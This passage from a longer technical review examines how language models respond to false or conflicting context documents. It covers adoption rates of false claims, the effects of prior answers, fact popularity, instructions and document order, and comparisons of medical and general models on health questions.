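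In practice, a model usually receives a false page along with other pages. When the team added four more documents on similar topics, GPT-4o adopted the false value in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%, and followed correct passages almost as often as before. The extra documents hurt Claude Opus more than they helped. It adopted false values only five percentage points less often, while its use of correct passages dropped from 90.1% to 77.8%. Most of that drop came from answers that matched neither the passage nor the model's prior knowledge.

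### Adoption before and after the model has answered

More recent models adopt false claims even more readily when the prompt contains no other information. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 PopQA questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each contradicting "document" was a single sentence stating a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In the first condition, the prompt contained this sentence followed by the question.

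Two further conditions showed the model its own earlier answer. In one, the prompt began by telling the model what it had said ("You said…") and then gave the false sentence. The other was a two-turn conversation. The first turn included the model's closed-book answer as its own reply. In the second, the user said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. The table shows how often each model switched to the false answer.

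| Model | False sentence alone | After "You said…" | After its own earlier reply | Own earlier reply, obscure facts | Own earlier reply, famous facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
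| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

These rates cover all the questions, including those the models got wrong without context, so they are not rates of adopted false context. Without context, GPT-5.5 was right on only 62% of the questions and Claude on 52%. The paper doesn't split the results for the false sentence alone by whether the model knew the answer, but the totals give a lower bound. GPT-5.5 failed to adopt about seven of the 450 false answers. Even if all seven were on questions it had answered correctly without context, it would have given up more than 97% of its right answers. The same calculation gives about 98% for Claude.

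Jeripity Venkata reports switching rates in the "You said…" condition separately for questions the model had answered correctly and those it had answered wrongly. GPT-5.5 switched on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had answered wrongly. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a clear difference, switching on 56.6% of the questions it had right and 83.0% of those it had wrong.

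Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted the contradicting passage more often when the conversation included their own earlier reply. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the conversation's structure, arguing that a model treats "You said…" as another claim by the user but its own earlier turn as a real commitment. This may be right, but the two-turn version also contained the phrase "New source disagrees", which the other conditions lacked. Being told that sources conflict could make a model more careful even if it had not already given an answer. A run with the phrase but no earlier reply would separate the two explanations.

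The model may also treat its earlier reply as a second piece of evidence. Xie and colleagues found a similar change when they gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it. GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it saw only two contradicting passages. ChatGPT kept its answer 43.0% of the time, compared with 3.7%. In both experiments, the model's answer appears in the prompt along with its rival, so the model doesn't have to recall it. This does not make the model more accurate in general, because a wrong answer can gain support in the same way.

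DeepSeek V3 kept its original answer less often than readers might infer from its 53.4% in the table. In the two-turn condition, it did so in only about a fifth of cases. A quarter of its replies followed neither source, for instance because the model hedged.

### Familiar facts are harder to displace

In the two-turn condition, four of the five models switched answers much more often on obscure facts than on famous ones. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page and divided the questions into three equal groups. Claude switched answers on 95.3% of the questions in the least-viewed group and 71.7% in the most-viewed. In a regression for each model, each one-unit increase in log page views lowered the odds of switching by 31–40%. The effect was weak for Gemini, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included replies that followed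 neither source.

The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as the rate at which GPT-5.5 adopts a false sentence about a well-known fact after committing to an answer. The paper's results give 71.0% for well-known facts and 94.6% for obscure ones. The difference matters for estimating how easily a false page could overturn common knowledge. The 71.0% rate is still high, and it applies only after a commitment. When the false sentence stood alone, GPT-5.5 adopted it for 98.7% of the well-known facts.

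Page views are a proxy for how often a fact appeared in the training data. Jeripity Venkata also tested whether facts that editors keep changing are easier to displace, using the number of edits to each subject's entry in the database Wikidata. The number of edits had no effect once the analysis included popularity. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the count covered every edit to the entry, not just changes to the relevant fact, and most of the questions were about facts that don't change, such as a film's director.

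Earlier experiments mostly agree that models are more likely to keep their answers when the fact is well known. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, and it kept its answer about 80% of the time on their most popular questions. Longpre and colleagues instead varied the popularity of the false name in the passage. T5 was more likely to accept a famous name than an obscure one, at least on material close to its training.

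The pattern does not hold in every model. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. In 17 of the models, answers about frequently mentioned countries were clearly more resistant to the false statement. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the effect disappeared. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on vast amounts of text may have learned even rarely mentioned countries so well that frequency no longer makes a difference. They also acknowledge that they measured word frequency in general English text, which may not match those models' training data.

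### Whether coherence explains the early disagreement

Jeripity Venkata proposes that the 2021 and 2023 studies had different results because their passages differed in coherence. When a tester swaps a name, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer, as the Washington Monument did, and the model can detect the mismatch. A freshly written passage has no such mismatch. The explanation is plausible, but the figures offered for it are unreliable.

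The paper calculates a gap of 49 points by subtracting the rate at which Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the document, which it gives as about 47%, from the rate at which Xie and colleagues' models followed it, which it gives as about 96%. These rates measure opposite behaviours. If Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the document 47% of the time, they followed it at most 53% of the time, and the gap would be at least 43 points. Longpre and colleagues also report no such 47% rate. Their results vary from almost no memorisation to 75%, depending on the training data and the questions. The 96% is close to ChatGPT's result on PopQA with two fluent passages, but the corresponding figures across all eight models and both question sets in that experiment range from 55% to 98%.

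The paper also describes a contradiction between Xie and colleagues and a study it credits to Augenstein. One finding is that models followed a document that contradicted their prior knowledge when they saw only that document. The other is that they resisted it when they also saw evidence supporting their prior knowledge. Both findings come from Xie and colleagues' paper, since the reference list entry for the Augenstein study gives that paper's identifier, so this was not a disagreement between research teams.

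Two studies provide better evidence on coherence than this comparison. Xie and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds of passage, and the models tended to keep their original answers when names were swapped but adopt the contradicting answer when the text was fluent. However, the fluent passages also contained detailed support for that answer, so coherence was not the only difference. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their one-sentence contradictions with fluent passages of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated the same false claim. The average probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by 0.01 to 0.57, with a median increase of 0.19.

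Part of that increase could come from length. Between the false sentence and the question, Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells, which had no bearing on the claim about Poland. Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, then gave the false answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. But in the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the same kind of filler often lowered adoption, by as much as 39 points. Length therefore can't explain the effect of the fluent passages on those models, so the content of the passages must have mattered.

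Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence, which the paper lists as a limitation, but its results show that models can adopt a false claim without a coherent passage. The false documents were bare sentences with no supporting detail, and three closed models adopted them at least 97% of the time, so a fluent passage could hardly have raised the rate. Detail seems to matter more when the prompt also contains evidence for the other side. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its own answer and one opposing it. When they cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer, ChatGPT's adoption of that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%.

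Coherence therefore explains some of the early disagreement but probably not most of it. Longpre and colleagues tested small models that they had trained on many of the same questions, and memorisation almost vanished on questions with unfamiliar answers. Their swapped passages were also mostly intelligible. Human graders found the new name grammatical in 84% of them and correctly picked it out as the answer in 82%, compared with 98% and 91% for the unaltered text.

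Among the open models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, larger ones relied more on memorised answers, as in the T5 experiments. But the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant can have a larger effect than size. On average, it lowered reliance on memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the standard Ministral-3 assistants. Results from one model family therefore do not predict another's.

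### What the model has been told to do

In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, the instruction changed behaviour more than any of the factors so far. For 100 of the questions, each model saw the same false sentence under two instructions. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told that the document might contain errors and to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 6.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11.8%. The two open models followed this second instruction much less often, with Llama 4 Maverick giving the false answer in 50.6% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

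So the closed models that followed the false sentence could still produce their original answers when asked. Gemini is the clearest case, because committing to an answer had barely affected it, while the instruction cut its adoption of the false sentence by 88 points. Near-total adoption seems to be a default when a prompt doesn't specify which source to use, and users may well prefer that default when they paste in a document they trust.

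The experiment doesn't show that developers should simply tell models to trust their own knowledge. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so we can't tell how much specifying the source would have achieved without the warning. More importantly, every document in the experiment was false, so an instruction to disregard documents could only improve factual accuracy. Lai and Huang wrote a similar prompt, which tells the model that if the context contradicts its knowledge, "the context is likely wrong; stick with your knowledge". A model that obeys this prompt will also ignore evidence that correctly updates an outdated answer.

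Prompt wording can have a large effect on the answer even when it contains no instruction about sources. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence the same and changed only how the prompt asked for the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the rate of memorised answers differed by up to 95 percentage points between a plain question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A result from a single template may therefore depend as much on the template as on the model.

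### The same answer under different tasks

Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on the instructions. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model's prior knowledge is that fishing is the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, but the model is given a passage in which many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. "Fishing" is an error if the task is to answer from the passage and correct if the task is to answer from prior knowledge.

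In the team's other tasks, the model had to copy a sentence, combine both sources, or report both answers when two passages conflicted. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's belief and two kinds that contradicted it. The plausible contradictions came from existing collections of questions with two answers, each supported by real text. GPT-4o produced the implausible ones by rewriting passages to contradict common knowledge or logic. For example, a plausible false cause of the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos is the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one is a dance party.

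The newest model in the paper's April 2026 revision is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief, GPT-5.2 chose the right option 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and to 71.8% with an implausible one. The smaller open models followed the same pattern, as the table shows for three of them. The table's second-to-last column covers plausible contradictions with an added explanation of why the contradicting answer was right.

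| Model and task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, own knowledge | 62.6% | 18.4% | 6.4% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65.3% | 28.5% | 42.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own knowledge | 82.8% | 48.5% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage only | 78.8% | 47.2% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, own knowledge | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |
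| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |

Adding an explanation made Qwen2.5-14B rely more on the passage. This raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% when the task was to follow the passage, but lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% when the task was to disregard it.

Implausible passages left GPT-5.2's own knowledge fairly intact, but when the task was to report what the passage said, they lowered its accuracy by about 31 points compared with a passage that agreed with that knowledge. The model was apparently correcting a text it had only been asked to report. The same problem would affect someone who wants a summary of a conspiracy theorist's claims, or a researcher who uses a judge model to grade answers against a reference that contradicts the judge's own knowledge. When the task was just to copy a sentence, contradictions made little difference.

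GPT-5.2's low score of 33.7% measures how well it followed an instruction about which source to use, so it does not show that the model stated falsehoods two-thirds of the time. The own-knowledge task counted as correct whatever answer the model had endorsed beforehand, even though the plausible alternatives had real support. A model that changes its mind after reading a sound passage has broken the instruction but may have become more accurate.

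This may also help explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than GPT-5.5, which gave the false answer in only 6.1% of cases when told to rely on its own knowledge. The tests differed as well as the models. Jeripity Venkata used short false claims about matters of record and warned the model that the document might be wrong. Sun and colleagues used real passages on questions where the evidence was divided, and had the model explain its answer before choosing an option. Firmer instructions would probably not have closed the gap. When Sun and colleagues changed "Try to" to "You MUST" for Mistral-7B, its accuracy on the own-knowledge task with a plausible contradiction rose only from 18.5% to 23.1%.

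The open models did worst when they had to combine the sources. When told to use both their own knowledge and a passage that plausibly contradicted it, they selected exactly the two expected answers in at most 2.1% of cases, and usually selected one of the two. An experiment that records only which side a model takes would not count this as a failure, because the model would need to give only one answer.

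### Results for newer models

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues published the most recent of these experiments, which tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B. They started from 150 university-level questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that suited the test and that every model could reliably answer. For each question, a language model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most tempting wrong option. They also tested the models on passages from Xie and colleagues and on *FaithEval*, an older benchmark with openly counterfactual claims.

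Every model knew the answers, so each switch to the wrong option was a case of adopted false context. The models switched in most cases on all the question sets except *FaithEval*, and most often on the psychology questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their right answers more often than the other three models. Fluent passages from 2023 still misled these models in most cases three years later, while blatant falsehoods had become fairly easy to resist. Plausible falsehoods were also harder to resist than blatant ones in *ClashEval* and for GPT-5.2 on the own-knowledge task.

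Adoption was common here but well below the 98–99% that Jeripity Venkata found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. That does not establish that newer models are more careful. Luo and colleagues asked for a two-to-four-sentence justification before the final answer, which gives a model a chance to detect the problem, and they used only facts that the models had strong prior knowledge of. Testing the older models the same way would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

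About a third of the responses pointed out the conflict, and in every model those responses were much more likely to end with the right answer. This correlation doesn't guarantee that getting models to mention conflicts more often would reduce adoption, because a model may mention a conflict mainly when it is already confident enough to reject the passage. Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes noted the contradiction but still gave the false answer.

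## Experiments that reverse the order of conflicting documents

To measure order flips, a tester puts a correct document and an incorrect one in the same prompt, records the model's answer, then swaps the documents and asks again. The question, the instructions and the text of each document stay the same, and the tester counts the answers that change.

### Two health pages in both orders

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran this test on six open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion weights, using the 920 yes/no health questions of *HealthContradict*. Each question comes with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Each model answered every question with no page, with the right page alone, with the wrong page alone, and with both pages in each order. As in the original benchmark, they took the answer from the probabilities of "YES"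 and "NO". They switched off the reasoning mode of the two models that reason by default.

On average, the models answered 82.4% of the questions correctly without a page, 91.6% with the right page and 42.5% with the wrong one. With both pages, they scored 82.5% if the right page came first, about the same as with no page, and 71.4% if it came second, 11 points lower.

All six models did better when the right page came first, by 2.1 to 19.3 points. Han and colleagues checked each gap with McNemar's test, which uses only the items where order changed the result and measures whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. The gap was statistically significant for five models but not for Qwen3.5-9B (p = 0.08). The test treats the 920 items as independent, but they reuse 81 questions with different pages, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.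 The other five models' p-values are below one in ten million, so their gaps would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

### Accuracy gaps and order flips

The accuracy gap understates how many answers depended on order, because some changes corrected wrong answers and offset others that introduced errors. Reversing the pages changed 18.6% of answers on average, with a range of 11.4% to 25.2% across models.

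With yes/no questions, every flip moves an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the two published figures are enough to work out both directions. If *f* is the share of answers that changed and *g* is the accuracy gap, then

Right only when the right page comes first = (f + g) / 2

Right only when the right page comes last = (f − g) / 2

The table applies this to the five general models. Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

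| Model | Answers changed | Accuracy gap | Right only with the right page first | Right only with the right page last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 25.2% | 19.3 points | 22.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1% | 9.0 points | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 13.7 points | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 15.2 points | 15.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.4% | 2.1 points | 6.8% | 4.7% |

The sixth model, the medical Meditron3-8B, changed 16.5% of its answers.

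The fourth column covers questions on which the model agreed with whichever page came first, and the last column covers those on which it agreed with whichever came last. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B flipped equally often, but nearly a third of Llama's flips favoured the last page, compared with about an eighth of Phi-4's. Han and colleagues describe Qwen3.5-9B as much closer to treating the two orders alike, which is true of its accuracy, but about one in nine of its answers still depended on the order.

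The split also affects how much a developer could gain by sorting the documents. If a search system reliably put the right page first, Phi-4 would gain correct answers on 22.3% of these questions and lose them on 3.0%, compared with the opposite order. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gains and losses would nearly cancel out. Phi-4's 84.7% accuracy with the right page first also looks less reliable, because it answered only about 62% of the questions correctly in both orders.

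The calculation fails when a model has more than two possible answers, since it can then switch between wrong answers or decline to answer in only one order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) addresses a similar problem in judge models that compare two summaries. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed the verdict on between 24% and 53% of pairs. When the judges could also answer "Equal", the study counted strict reversals separately from pairs that had a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Tests with conflicting documents could use the same distinction, since a change from "yes" to "the sources disagree" is smaller than a change from "yes" to "no".

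### Confidence in answers that depend on order

A developer might hope that a model would be unsure of the answers that order can change, so that software could withhold them. Han and colleagues tested this by taking the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and took the weighted average of the gaps:

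ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. The error is zero if the model's accuracy matches its confidence in every bin, so that, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

The average error was 0.057 when the models saw only the right page and 0.456 when they saw only the wrong page. With only the wrong page, they were typically very confident but right less than half the time. When they saw both pages, the average error was 0.084 with the right page first and 0.168 with the wrong page first. Putting the wrong page first lowered average accuracy by 11.1 percentage points but average confidence by only 1.1.

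One question in the set was whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and the benchmark's answer is yes. One page recommended workouts for people with poor cholesterol numbers, and the other said that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol". Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the first page came first and "no" when the second did, with a probability that rounds to 1.000 both times. The quoted passages conflict less sharply than their labels suggest, because the supporting page mentions raising HDL (the protective kind of cholesterol) and lowering triglycerides, and the opposing page denies only a direct effect. A careful reader could defend either answer, but could hardly be completely certain of "yes" in one order and "no" in the other.

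Contradictions also did not reliably make the models less confident. Average confidence fell when the team added the wrong page to a prompt that contained the right one, but Qwen3-8B became slightly more confident when they added the right page to a prompt that contained the wrong one. Both results held whichever page came first.

Han and colleagues therefore built a score for deciding which questions a system should answer and which it should decline:

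Score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

In this formula, *c* is the model's confidence, *r* is a separate classifier's estimate of the chance that the model is confidently wrong, and α is set to 0.5. When the wrong page came first, answering only the quarter of questions with the highest scores gave accuracy 14.4 points higher than answering only the quarter with the highest confidence. When the prompt contained only the wrong page, the gain was 33.4 points.

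These gains may not carry over to a working system. The team trained a separate classifier for each condition, but in practice nobody knows in advance whether a retrieved page is wrong or which of two pages is right. A variant trained instead on large drops in confidence, compared with the right page alone, detected errors less well than plain confidence did. The questions are also repeated, so unless all copies of a question fall on the same side of the split between training and test data, the classifier can appear to detect conflict when it has only learned which questions a model gets wrong.

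### Why some experiments favour the first document and others the last

*ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite preference. It gave models one passage that matched their prior knowledge and one that contradicted it, and larger models tended to favour the later one. With the contradicting passage last, the memorisation ratio was 56.4% for Llama-2-7B and 39.0% for Llama-2-70B. Order does not explain the whole difference, because the larger model also kept fewer of its original answers when the order was random.

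*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) also shows a preference for later evidence. The team generated artificial records of a risk that rises or falls over time, then gave seven open models a written summary and a series of numbers that pointed to opposite forecasts. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last. The effect was especially strong when one source was a deliberately wrong forecast from an outside tool. When the correct observations came first and the false forecast last, Qwen3 and Gemma models often got almost no answers right, although they could solve the same problems nearly perfectly from the observations alone.

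By contrast, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a modest advantage for the first document. Naphade collected 1,635 controversial yes/no questions with web paragraphs arguing each side, and tested whether models kept their closed-book answer when a paragraph supporting it came before or after an opposing one. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer when the supporting paragraph came first. Many of the questions have no agreed answer, so a change of answer is not necessarily an error, and the experiment measures persuasion.

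*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) used much shorter texts. Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, read two conflicting recommendations, such as "Use Agile" and "Use Waterfall", and had to choose one. Fitch tested 13 word pairs in ten versions of the prompt, and in every version the model favored the first recommendation on average. The size of this effect depended on the version, even though the word pairs stayed the same. Moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied the odds that the model chose it by about 1.4 in one version and 5.9 in another.

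The table sets out how the designs differ.

| Experiment | Conflicting material | Position of the question | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two web pages | Before the documents | First |
| Naphade | Web paragraphs for and against | Before the documents | First |
| Fitch | Two short recommendations | After the documents | First |
| Su and colleagues | Two generated passages | After the documents | Last, in larger models |
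| Carletti and colleagues | Text against numbers or a forecast | After the documents | Last, in most cases |

These five experiments don't establish whether the position of the question explains the disagreement, because their models and materials also differ and none of them moved the question while keeping the rest the same. Putting the question first could favor the first document, since the model can already use the question when it processes that document, while putting it at the end could favor the last document, which the model has just processed. But Fitch also put the question at the end and still found a preference for the first text.

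Document order affects models differently, even when the documents are the same. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to answer from a trustworthy and an untrustworthy source that contradicted each other. Llama models relied far more on the earlier source, GPT-4o often relied more on the last one, and order usually made no difference for Gemma models and o3-mini.

Yet a model's preferred position does not seem to be fixed either. Qwen3-8B strongly favoured the first page in the health experiment. Carletti and colleagues tested it along with six other models, and nearly all seven were sensitive to order and generally did better when the correct source came last. A developer therefore can't assume that a preference found in one study will hold for another kind of prompt.

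The stated source and date of the documents can also have a larger effect than their order. In the version of Fitch's prompt that set the two influences directly against each other, presenting one text as a recent team update and the other as an older official guideline changed the odds about eightfold, while swapping their positions changed the odds by a factor of about 1.7.

### Proposed causes

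One explanation for a preference for early text is causal masking, which lets each word draw only on the words before it, so the first document can influence the processing of everything after it. Many models also develop attention sinks, where parts of the network give very high weight to the first few tokens regardless of their content. A preference for late text may come from training, if predicting the next word depends mostly on what came just before it.

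*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested these ideas by training small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models that had to repeat the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and models that had to repeat only the last few words recalled the end best. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled both ends better than the middle. A larger Llama model recalled nearly everything but tended to start from either end.

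The team then tested the two suspected causes of the preference for early words. A recurrent network, an older design that reads in one direction, showed the same preference, but T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. Disrupting the layers with attention sinks removed the advantage of early words and hardly affected recall of the last few. This is good evidence about list recall in small models, but it has two limitations. The recurrent network and T5 differ in more than reading direction, and disrupting whole layers also damaged recall of words in the middle of the list.

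Choosing between contradictory documents differs from recalling a list because a model may find both claims and still have to decide between them. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the simpler skill of finding an answer, by placing one document that contained it at five different positions among 19 that did not. In English, Qwen3-8B's accuracy varied by only 3.5 points between its best and worst positions, while Han and colleagues found a 15.2-point gap for the same model with two contradictory pages. The two studies also used different questions and scoring, but trouble finding the right document probably accounts for only a small part of the larger gap.

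Models can also detect a contradiction and still be sensitive to order. Naphade's models pointed out the conflict between documents in about 90% of cases. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw, and often chose correctly in only one order. A judge model reviewed the explanations given for these correct choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of its explanations, so most of its correct choices were not guesses. The audit does not establish whether it also detected the flaw when it chose wrongly in the other order.

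In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to a summary by measuring how much more probable the summary became when they added that document. When the documents described different things with the same name, the first contributed 69.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. The team found a similar preference for early documents in the model's internal activity. Neither measurement establishes whether causal masking, attention sinks or something else causes this preference.

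Removing a repeated phrase such as "is Agile" did not weaken the model's preference for the first text, so Fitch rejected the simpler explanation that the model copies the first answer after such a phrase. Removing the phrase strengthened the preference when the texts had neutral headings and had no detectable effect when the headings described the sources. The preference was stronger when the wording of the two texts differed only in the answer, but Fitch's design could not fully separate this effect from that of a difference in how many arrangements each version allowed.

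Reasoning before answering may reduce order effects, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that reasoning first made models less sensitive to the position of the correct option in English multiple-choice questions. They call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune", but did not test them on contradictory documents. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed almost nothing, but asked for it only after the model had answered, which biased the reasoning toward that answer. The models in the health experiment answered immediately, so their flip rates might be lower if they could reason first.

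### Controls for an order effect

As with closed-book comparisons, a tester who samples answers at random has to subtract the changes that occur between two runs of the same prompt. Reversing the order requires a second baseline, because moving text can change an answer when the model is nearly undecided, even if the documents don't conflict. The tester could measure how often this happens by reversing two documents that agree, then subtract that rate to find how many changes depend on the contradiction.

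Everything else about the documents must stay the same when they trade places. A label such as "Document 1" can imply a ranking, and real search results usually put the most relevant page first. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found that models drew most on the first documents when the prompts presented them in ranked order, but drew on all positions about equally when the documents were shuffled. This suggests that the models had been following relevance rather than position. The prompt must also be short enough for the model to read in full, because cutting off the end would remove part of whichever document came last.

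Fitch argues that simply swapping the documents is not enough, because a model may prefer one of the answer words. A model that likes the word "Waterfall" may seem to trust whichever source recommends it. Fitch therefore used four prompts for each pair of words, covering both orders and both assignments of the words to the sources. If e₁ to e₄ are the model's preferences for "Waterfall" in the four prompts, the average effect of position is

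Position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

In e₁ and e₄ "Waterfall" comes last, and in e₂ and e₃ it comes first. A negative result therefore means the model favours the first text.

Fitch's objection matters most for measuring which source a model follows. If the tester swaps the documents and compares answers to the same question, a bias toward one word is equally strong in both prompts and mostly cancels out of the position effect. A strong bias toward "yes" can still hide the effect by keeping the answer the same even when order shifts the probabilities.

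Testers should also vary the order and labels of the answer options. When Carletti and colleagues changed these, Qwen3-4B's accuracy shifted by about 20 points on average with conflicting sources, but by about one point with a single source. Testers should also try several templates, with the question before the documents in some and after them in others, because Fitch's effect varied so much with wording.

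Many researchers randomise the order instead, as Triedman and Shmatikov did with the arguments in *MILLSTONE*. This stops position from favouring one side on average, but it doesn't show which answers would have changed if the order were reversed.

Even with these controls, an order flip has more than one cause. With the wrong page first, Phi-4 answered 34.7% of the health questions incorrectly. Reversing the pages corrected its errors on 22.3% of the questions. Removing the wrong page corrected its errors on at least 26.7%, since the model was wrong on only 8.0% with the right page alone.

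## Comparisons of specialised and general models

Meditron3-8B, the medical model in the health-page order experiment, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that its developers trained further on medical text. Such training might add knowledge that helps a model reject false health pages, but it might also make the model more likely to accept anything that resembles medical writing. The most direct test is to give the same questions and documents to a specialised model and the general model it came from.

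### The design of *HealthContradict*

Zhang and colleagues used *HealthContradict* for this comparison. They took the questions from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TREC had produced 130 suitable health questions in 2019, 2021 and 2022. Experts had given each question an answer backed by scientific evidence and labelled retrieved web pages by the answer they supported. The team kept questions that had pages supporting opposing answers and paired each page with an opposing one, using each page only once. This left 81 questions, such as whether copper bracelets reduce arthritis pain, and 920 pairs of pages.

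The pages average 2,347 words, and the longest has over 30,000. The ten most common sources that Zhang and colleagues list include Healthline and WebMD, but also emfnews.org and cellphoneradiationtoday.com. The team used the same five prompt conditions as the later order experiment, with one closed-book answer per question.

The team tested three medical models, the general model each was based on, GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows their accuracy, and its last row shows the accuracy of a hypothetical model that always answers "no".

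| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.3% | 28.6% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B (medical) | 33.8% | 48.3% | 35.2% | 51.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medical) | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
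| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| Always "no" | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |

The larger models scored similarly on ordinary medical exams. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 60.3% and Meditron3-8B scored 63.0%. When the prompt included documents, however, Meditron3-8B led by at least 20 points in every condition.

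Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical models are strong partly because they use correct documents and resist incorrect ones. All three medical models used the correct document better than their general counterparts did, but Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B was 13.2 points worse than the general Qwen2.5-7B at resisting the incorrect one. GPT-4o, which has no medical counterpart in the test, did best in every condition with a document.

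### Error rates and counts for the 8B pair

The team calculated conditional error rates only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Meditron3-8B. When the closed-book answer was wrong, Llama's answer stayed wrong despite the correct document in 66.5% of cases, compared with 38.3% for Meditron3-8B. When the closed-book answer was right, the incorrect document made it wrong in 58.7% of cases for Llama and 31.9% for Meditron3-8B. Greater reliance on documents alone would have lowered the first rate but raised the second, so the medical model must have differed in some other way.

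Combining these rates with the accuracy scores gives the approximate number of instances behind them.

| Out of 920 instances | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a document | 717 | 758 |
| Wrong without a document | 203 | 162 |
| Correct document: still wrong | 135 | 62 |
| Correct document: wrong answer corrected | 68 | 100 |
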